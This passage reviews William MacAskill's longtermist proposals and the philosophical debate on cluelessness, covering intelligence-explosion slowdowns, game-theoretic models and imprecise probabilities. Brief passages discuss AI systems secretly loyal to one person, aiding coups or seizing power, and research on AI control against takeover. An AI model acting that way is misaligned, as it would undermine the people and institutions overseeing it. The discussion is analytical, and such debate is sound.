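MacAskill's 2025 essay *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, turns the rule about options into proposals for governments and AI developers. He warns that nobody has vetted these proposals deeply and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

Preventing autocracy comes first, because an autocrat with advanced AI could close off choices for everyone else. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems could be loyal to one person, openly or secretly. A small group could also gain sole access to systems capable of planning a coup. MacAskill suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

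His proposals on space are meant to stop a temporary lead from becoming permanent. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed the solar system's resources could outgrow all others without fighting them. He would delay such claims, perhaps through an agreement that takes effect once the space economy is 1 percent the size of the Earth's.

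MacAskill recommends expiry dates for new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

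MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion, which would delay many irreversible decisions at once. The obstacle is that if either the United States or China slows down, the other can go faster. He thinks cooperation is easier than it looks because each country would probably discover the other's cheating and could respond.

A simple model shows how much depends on that. Suppose each country gains 3 points a round while both go slowly. One that cheats gains 5 points once, and after that both race and gain 1 point a round. If d is the probability that there will be another round, keeping the agreement pays when

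3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

which requires d to be at least 50 percent. In ordinary arms control there is nearly always another round. During an intelligence explosion, a country that cheated for a few months might win outright, and the threat of later retaliation would mean little.

MacAskill's remedy is for one country or coalition to have a large enough lead that it can slow down without losing it. He thinks China might accept an American lead in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits, and that the United States should want to make that promise. He argues that having 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than having an 80 percent chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, so the argument depends on the last fifth of the pie being worth less than each earlier fifth, which is plausible when the pie is enormous. Because a single leader could become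 an autocrat, MacAskill would spread power among several companies or democratic countries.

### Does this settle the question of speed?

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours plainly that he recommends slowing the intelligence explosion. He does not oppose growth, and thinks an economy growing by about 10 percent a year would be good. The essay is less clear about the years before the explosion. He suggests that democracies might accelerate their own AI development to stop autocracies from dominating, and one of his routes to a safe slowdown has the United States investing heavily to stay ahead. He therefore has an answer for the most dangerous period but not for the years before it, when going faster might secure the lead that makes slowing possible, or might start the explosion before anyone is ready.

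Support for slowing AI development has since spread. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In October, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that AI companies were themselves suggesting coordination to slow progress. However, companies give up little by suggesting this until an agreement binds them.

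### How much time is left to learn

In 2022 MacAskill could reasonably plan on having decades to prepare. In 2025 he took seriously the possibility that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2028. He also told 80,000 Hours that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress, because AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If that growth ends before AGI arrives, people may have longer to prepare.

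If there is a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, a three-year study of how to prepare has a 20 percent chance of finishing too late. That is well below the 56 percent risk at which waiting stopped being worthwhile in the earlier funding example, so learning can still be worthwhile. But it should be done in short projects that produce early results.

MacAskill's work in 2026 fits this shorter timetable. In an interview recorded in February, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he argued against aiming for any specific utopia, because locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors nobody can yet see. He wants developers to make AI systems very risk-averse and to pay them for their work. A system that can count on a modest reward has less reason to risk trying to seize power, so people would still be able to correct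 their mistakes.

Money may become more useful for learning once AI can do research. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. A donor who keeps some money back for this preserves an option, but it could expire within months. MacAskill and Taylor also discuss why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving, which would help those who could not decide quickly enough.

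### Whether influence closes options

Money, skilled people and access to decision-makers look like options, and effective altruists have gained a great deal of each. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from a major funder of AI safety to an AI company to help design the character of its model, Claude. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complained that the listing had enriched many staff who sympathize with effective altruism.

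Gaining influence can also limit a movement's freedom to act. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and that its members are too willing to let AI inherit the future. If the first charge is right, effective altruists have gained a say in how companies build AI but lost the ability to oppose building it. The second charge is more serious because a handover to AI might be impossible to reverse. Williams's argument therefore supports the objection as it applies to effective altruism. Other people can still call for a halt, and Williams wants humanists to take the lead.

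Some evidence counts against the idea that company ties explain the movement's views. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company affiliations, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The survey shows that independent experts share the worry, but not that people with shares in an AI company would support measures that made those shares worthless.

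The influence may also achieve less than its holders hope. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, but thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead over its rivals to use for slowing down. Political prominence has brought opposition too. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Someone who joins an AI company to keep options open should decide beforehand what would make them resign or object in public, and make sure they could afford to do it.

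## Whether any action is robustly good

MacAskill's first rule works only if people can tell which actions do good in most futures. Some philosophers doubt that they can, because most of an action's effects may lie in a future nobody can foresee. They call this problem cluelessness, which means having no good grounds for judging whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. If people are clueless even about clean energy, they cannot use the first rule to choose any action.

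### Effects that cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman set out an influential version of the argument in 2000. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to count every consequence, and these continue for as long as history does. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the point with a priest named Johann Kühberger, who told a colleague that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

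Trivial actions can matter just as much. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children then affect everyone who comes after them.

These effects probably don't balance out eventually. If each of 10,000 effects adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total will typically end up about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. Nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

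The expected values are easier to compare. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. Greaves therefore gives both stories the same probability, so their effects on expected value cancel exactly. That leaves only the foreseeable benefit, which is a good reason to help.

Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. The principle can give contradictory answers. If a book's colour is unknown, the chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since doctors and statisticians rely on one when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness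 Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between easy and hard cases fails, so even everyday choices remain a problem. But the two stories about the old lady are nearly as symmetrical as possible, and MacAskill's rules are for much larger decisions anyway.

### Effects that pull in different directions

Greaves thinks the problem is real for large decisions. She describes cases of complex cluelessness, in which we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one action, other reasons to expect them to favour the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

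Her example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. Mogensen finds that studies disagree about how far the fall in births offsets the lives saved. A larger population could damage the environment, but it could also produce more inventions. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

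One response is to replace exact probabilities with a set of probability functions, each consistent with the evidence. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, under which a person prefers one action to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation seems clearly better if long-run effects are ignored. To show how much those effects could matter, Mogensen cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If the evidence can't rule out that bednets raise that risk very slightly, Make-A-Wish will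 have higher expected value on some probability function in the set, and an impartial donor need not prefer the bednets.

Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-run future do any better, because nobody has been able to watch such efforts succeed or fail over centuries. He admits that he can't prove a reasonable person's probabilities must be so widely spread. He is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual recommendations are correct, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

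The maximality rule also has awkward results. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. The rule allows them to refuse a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and then to refuse a second bet with the payoffs reversed, even though taking both would guarantee them $5.

### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that funding AI safety is unlike helping someone across the road, because the funding has an intended effect. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the funding is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

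Section 7.4 of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" discusses imprecise probabilities and considers how low the estimates would have to be for AI safety to do less good than bednets. Its example assumes that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and that spending $1 billion lowers that chance by 0.001 percent of itself.

lives saved = 10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000

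That is 0.001 lives per $100, compared with about 0.022 for bednets at $4,500 a life. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of numbers unreasonable. They also think, less confidently, that no reasonable set of probability functions would include it.

Their reply assumes that the uncertainty is about how much good the money does. In the calculation above, spending always lowers the risk, even if only slightly. But suppose spending $1 billion has a probability p of preventing a catastrophe and a probability q of causing one that would not otherwise have happened.

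expected lives saved = (p − q) × number of future people

A larger future raises the stakes but doesn't change whether the expected value of the spending is positive or negative. Greaves and MacAskill suggest 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound for p. At that value, the spending is good only if q is below 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it is. They list the treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

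### Outcomes nobody has imagined

Greaves and MacAskill also discuss unawareness. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They respond by adding a catch-all to the calculation, which covers every possibility the decision-maker hasn't thought of.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody can estimate the value of the catch-all precisely enough to compare large-scale strategies.

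MacAskill starts from the fact that people can only think about the far future in broad categories. The category "misaligned AI takes over" includes a world in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 percent of the resources. The value of preventing a takeover depends on how likely each version is, and on versions nobody has described.

DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. For this work to be good overall, a future run by humans has to be better than one run by AI, and the research has to make a human-run future more likely without doing greater harm elsewhere. But the humans who end up in charge might be malevolent, or the research might make AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni suggests that the work could lower the chance of an AI takeover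 by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. He says he made these numbers up, and he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range.

Many people would fall back on intuition here. DiGiovanni thinks intuition works well for everyday choices, such as whether a sandwich is safe to eat, because people understand roughly how food affects them and have eaten a lot of it. They have no such experience of superintelligence or settling space. The possibilities they think of are also a biased sample. People who are eager to act may think mostly of ways their plan could succeed, while cautious people notice the dangers. Nobody can correct for this without knowing which bias is stronger. If someone objects that intuition only has to be slightly better than chance, DiGiovanni asks what evidence shows that it is.

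His conclusion follows from a rule like Mogensen's, by which one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability distribution the evidence allows. Suppose an action gains 10 units in one version of the future and loses 10 in another. One allowed distribution gives the good version an 80 percent chance, and another gives it 20 percent.

expected value under the first = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

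expected value under the second = 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6

The action is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor equally good. If the two were equally good, a small bonus would make the action better. But adding 1 unit to both of its outcomes only changes them to 7 and −5, so the two options remain incomparable. DiGiovanni thinks any two strategies are incomparable when people judge them purely by their effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times.

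### The funding example with an overlooked case

The robust plan B in the earlier funding example gained 2 units whether or not a theory was true. Suppose the funder has overlooked a case in which it loses 50. If that case has probability q, then

expected value of B = 2 × (1 − q) − 50q = 2 − 52q

which is negative once q is more than about 3.8 percent. If the loss were 500 units, 0.4 percent would be enough. A plan can therefore do well in every future on the funder's list and still be a bad bet.

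The overlooked cases could also be good. Suppose the funder gives them a total probability of 10 percent, and each one either gains or loses 50 units. Plan B is still worth choosing as long as losses account for less than 68 percent of that probability. Someone who thinks the overlooked cases are about as likely to be good as bad can therefore choose Plan B. DiGiovanni would deny that they have any grounds for thinking so, because these cases don't have exact counterparts, unlike the stories about the old lady's road.

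A funder who does nothing also faces possibilities they have overlooked. A disaster that would strike whichever plan the funder chose doesn't affect the choice between plans, so the funder only needs to worry about surprises that affect one option more than another. That is a smaller problem, although nobody can say how much smaller.

### Hard comparisons and impossible ones

One reply to DiGiovanni is that he has shown only that the comparison is hard. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that it would be too glib just to assign numbers and move on, but he doesn't think imprecise probabilities are the best solution and would instead describe the estimates as fragile. For example, a person might give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to one they know may be bent. The second estimate is fragile because a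 few tosses could change it a lot, but it can still guide a bet. Its fragility is also a good reason to toss the coin a few times before betting, and MacAskill's third rule recommends this kind of learning.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* takes a more practical position. It argues that people can have reasons to prefer an action because of its consequences even when its expected value isn't higher on every reasonable set of probabilities, and that they should favour simple, robust arguments over complicated ones. This fits MacAskill's approach well. But simple arguments may not be more reliable about the far future. The medieval argument for spreading Christianity, for example, was also simple.

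DiGiovanni accepts that, on his view, impartial altruism can't rank a $100 donation to an animal charity above torturing one's own family, though he adds that other moral reasons still forbid the torture. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of his premises is wrong, even if they can't say which. DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument in *Cluelessness* in June and asked for direct critiques of it.

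He also leaves people free to choose on other grounds, including benefits closer to home. This matters for MacAskill's list because a person who gave up on judging the long run could still support clean energy and cleaner indoor air for their near-term health benefits, but would have much less reason to support a project whose only benefits are centuries away.

### Whether options and learning escape the objection

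Building options and learning more may look safer, since neither requires knowing yet what is best. Greaves and MacAskill similarly suggest in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that if no project is clearly worth funding, society could pay for research into better ones, or save the money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. They calculate that even a 90 percent chance of a government misusing the fund within a century is only about a 2 percent risk each year, which investment returns could outweigh.

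That calculation treats misused money as lost, but misused money could also do harm. A commenter in the discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* points out that a growing pile of resources may attract groups with military and political power. Research can also backfire. DiGiovanni's series gives the example of early warnings about AI risk, which may have encouraged people to found AI companies. He applies his argument to research too, so anyone who accepts it can't avoid the problem by choosing to learn more. In ordinary expected-value reasoning, free information never makes a decision worse on average, but Mogensen notes that the maximality rule sometimes permits people to turn it down.

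Small trials still have an advantage over full commitment. Suppose the funder first tests plan B on a small scale, at no cost, and the test has a 50 percent chance of revealing the overlooked case in time to cancel.

expected value of B with a trial = 2 × (1 − q) − 25q = 2 − 27q

The plan is now worth trying unless q is above about 7.4 percent, nearly twice the earlier limit. A trial helps only with harms that appear early. A trial of a new air filter can show whether it irritates people's lungs, but no trial can show how a change in values will turn out in a thousand years. Keeping options open helps more when harms appear late, because later generations can respond to harms that nobody today could have detected.

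### Reviewers who find the book overconfident

Cluelessness concerns what nobody can know, but some reviewers criticize MacAskill for missing things he could have found out. Stein accuses him of "epistemic hubris", or too much confidence in his own knowledge, and extends the criticism of his pandemic chapter to how longtermists judge their own record. Stein adds that public health scholars had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic since the mid-1990s, and that the vaccine coalition CEPI started in 2017 with $460 million, compared with the $100 million or more that MacAskill credits to a longtermist funder. If longtermists overrate their past predictions, they are likely to be too quick to call their next project robustly good.

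Stein also connects hubris with the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill was a close associate of Bankman-Fried and had promoted him as a figure in effective altruism. Raising money for later use looked like a good way to build options, but the fraud at FTX was the kind of overlooked case that can make such a plan do more harm than good. People could have discovered the fraud, unlike the effects of bednets on the distant future. Stein argues that investors and customers would have avoided such frauds if they had asked specialists to check the founders' claims.

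The third rule already recommends this kind of checking, but people tend to investigate where they feel unsure, and MacAskill presumably felt sure about the history of pandemic funding. It would be better to have a specialist read the claims that seem safest, especially those that make the group making them look good.

Lifland disputed the size of MacAskill's probabilities, while the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, disputes how MacAskill combines them. MacAskill gives roughly a one-in-three chance each to a breakdown in international coordination and to long technological stagnation, either of which could stall the move away from fossil fuels. Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats the two as independent. If they were, the chance of both happening, which is the worst combination, would be 11 percent. If they always happened together,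 that chance would triple to 33 percent, though the chance of at least one happening would fall from 56 to 33 percent.

This exposes a gap in the usual test for robust actions. Someone who checks a plan separately against a war, stagnation and a pandemic may never ask how it would do if all of them happened at once. Emergency food production, for example, looks more dependable if countries are still trading. The first rule can easily accommodate this if the list of futures includes some in which several things go wrong together.

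Schliesser's other complaint is harder to meet. He wants MacAskill to show more openly where his probabilities come from, and to offer some theory of how international institutions work, since so many of the risks depend on them. MacAskill's treatment of extreme climate change has the same problem. He thinks the subject is too little studied, but finds it "hard to see" how even seven to ten degrees of warming could lead directly to civilisational collapse. Without a good account of how societies hold together under stress, failing to see a route to collapse is only weak evidence that there isn't one. People who follow the rule to learn more would look for such an account, but they still have to decide what to do about warming before anyone has found it.
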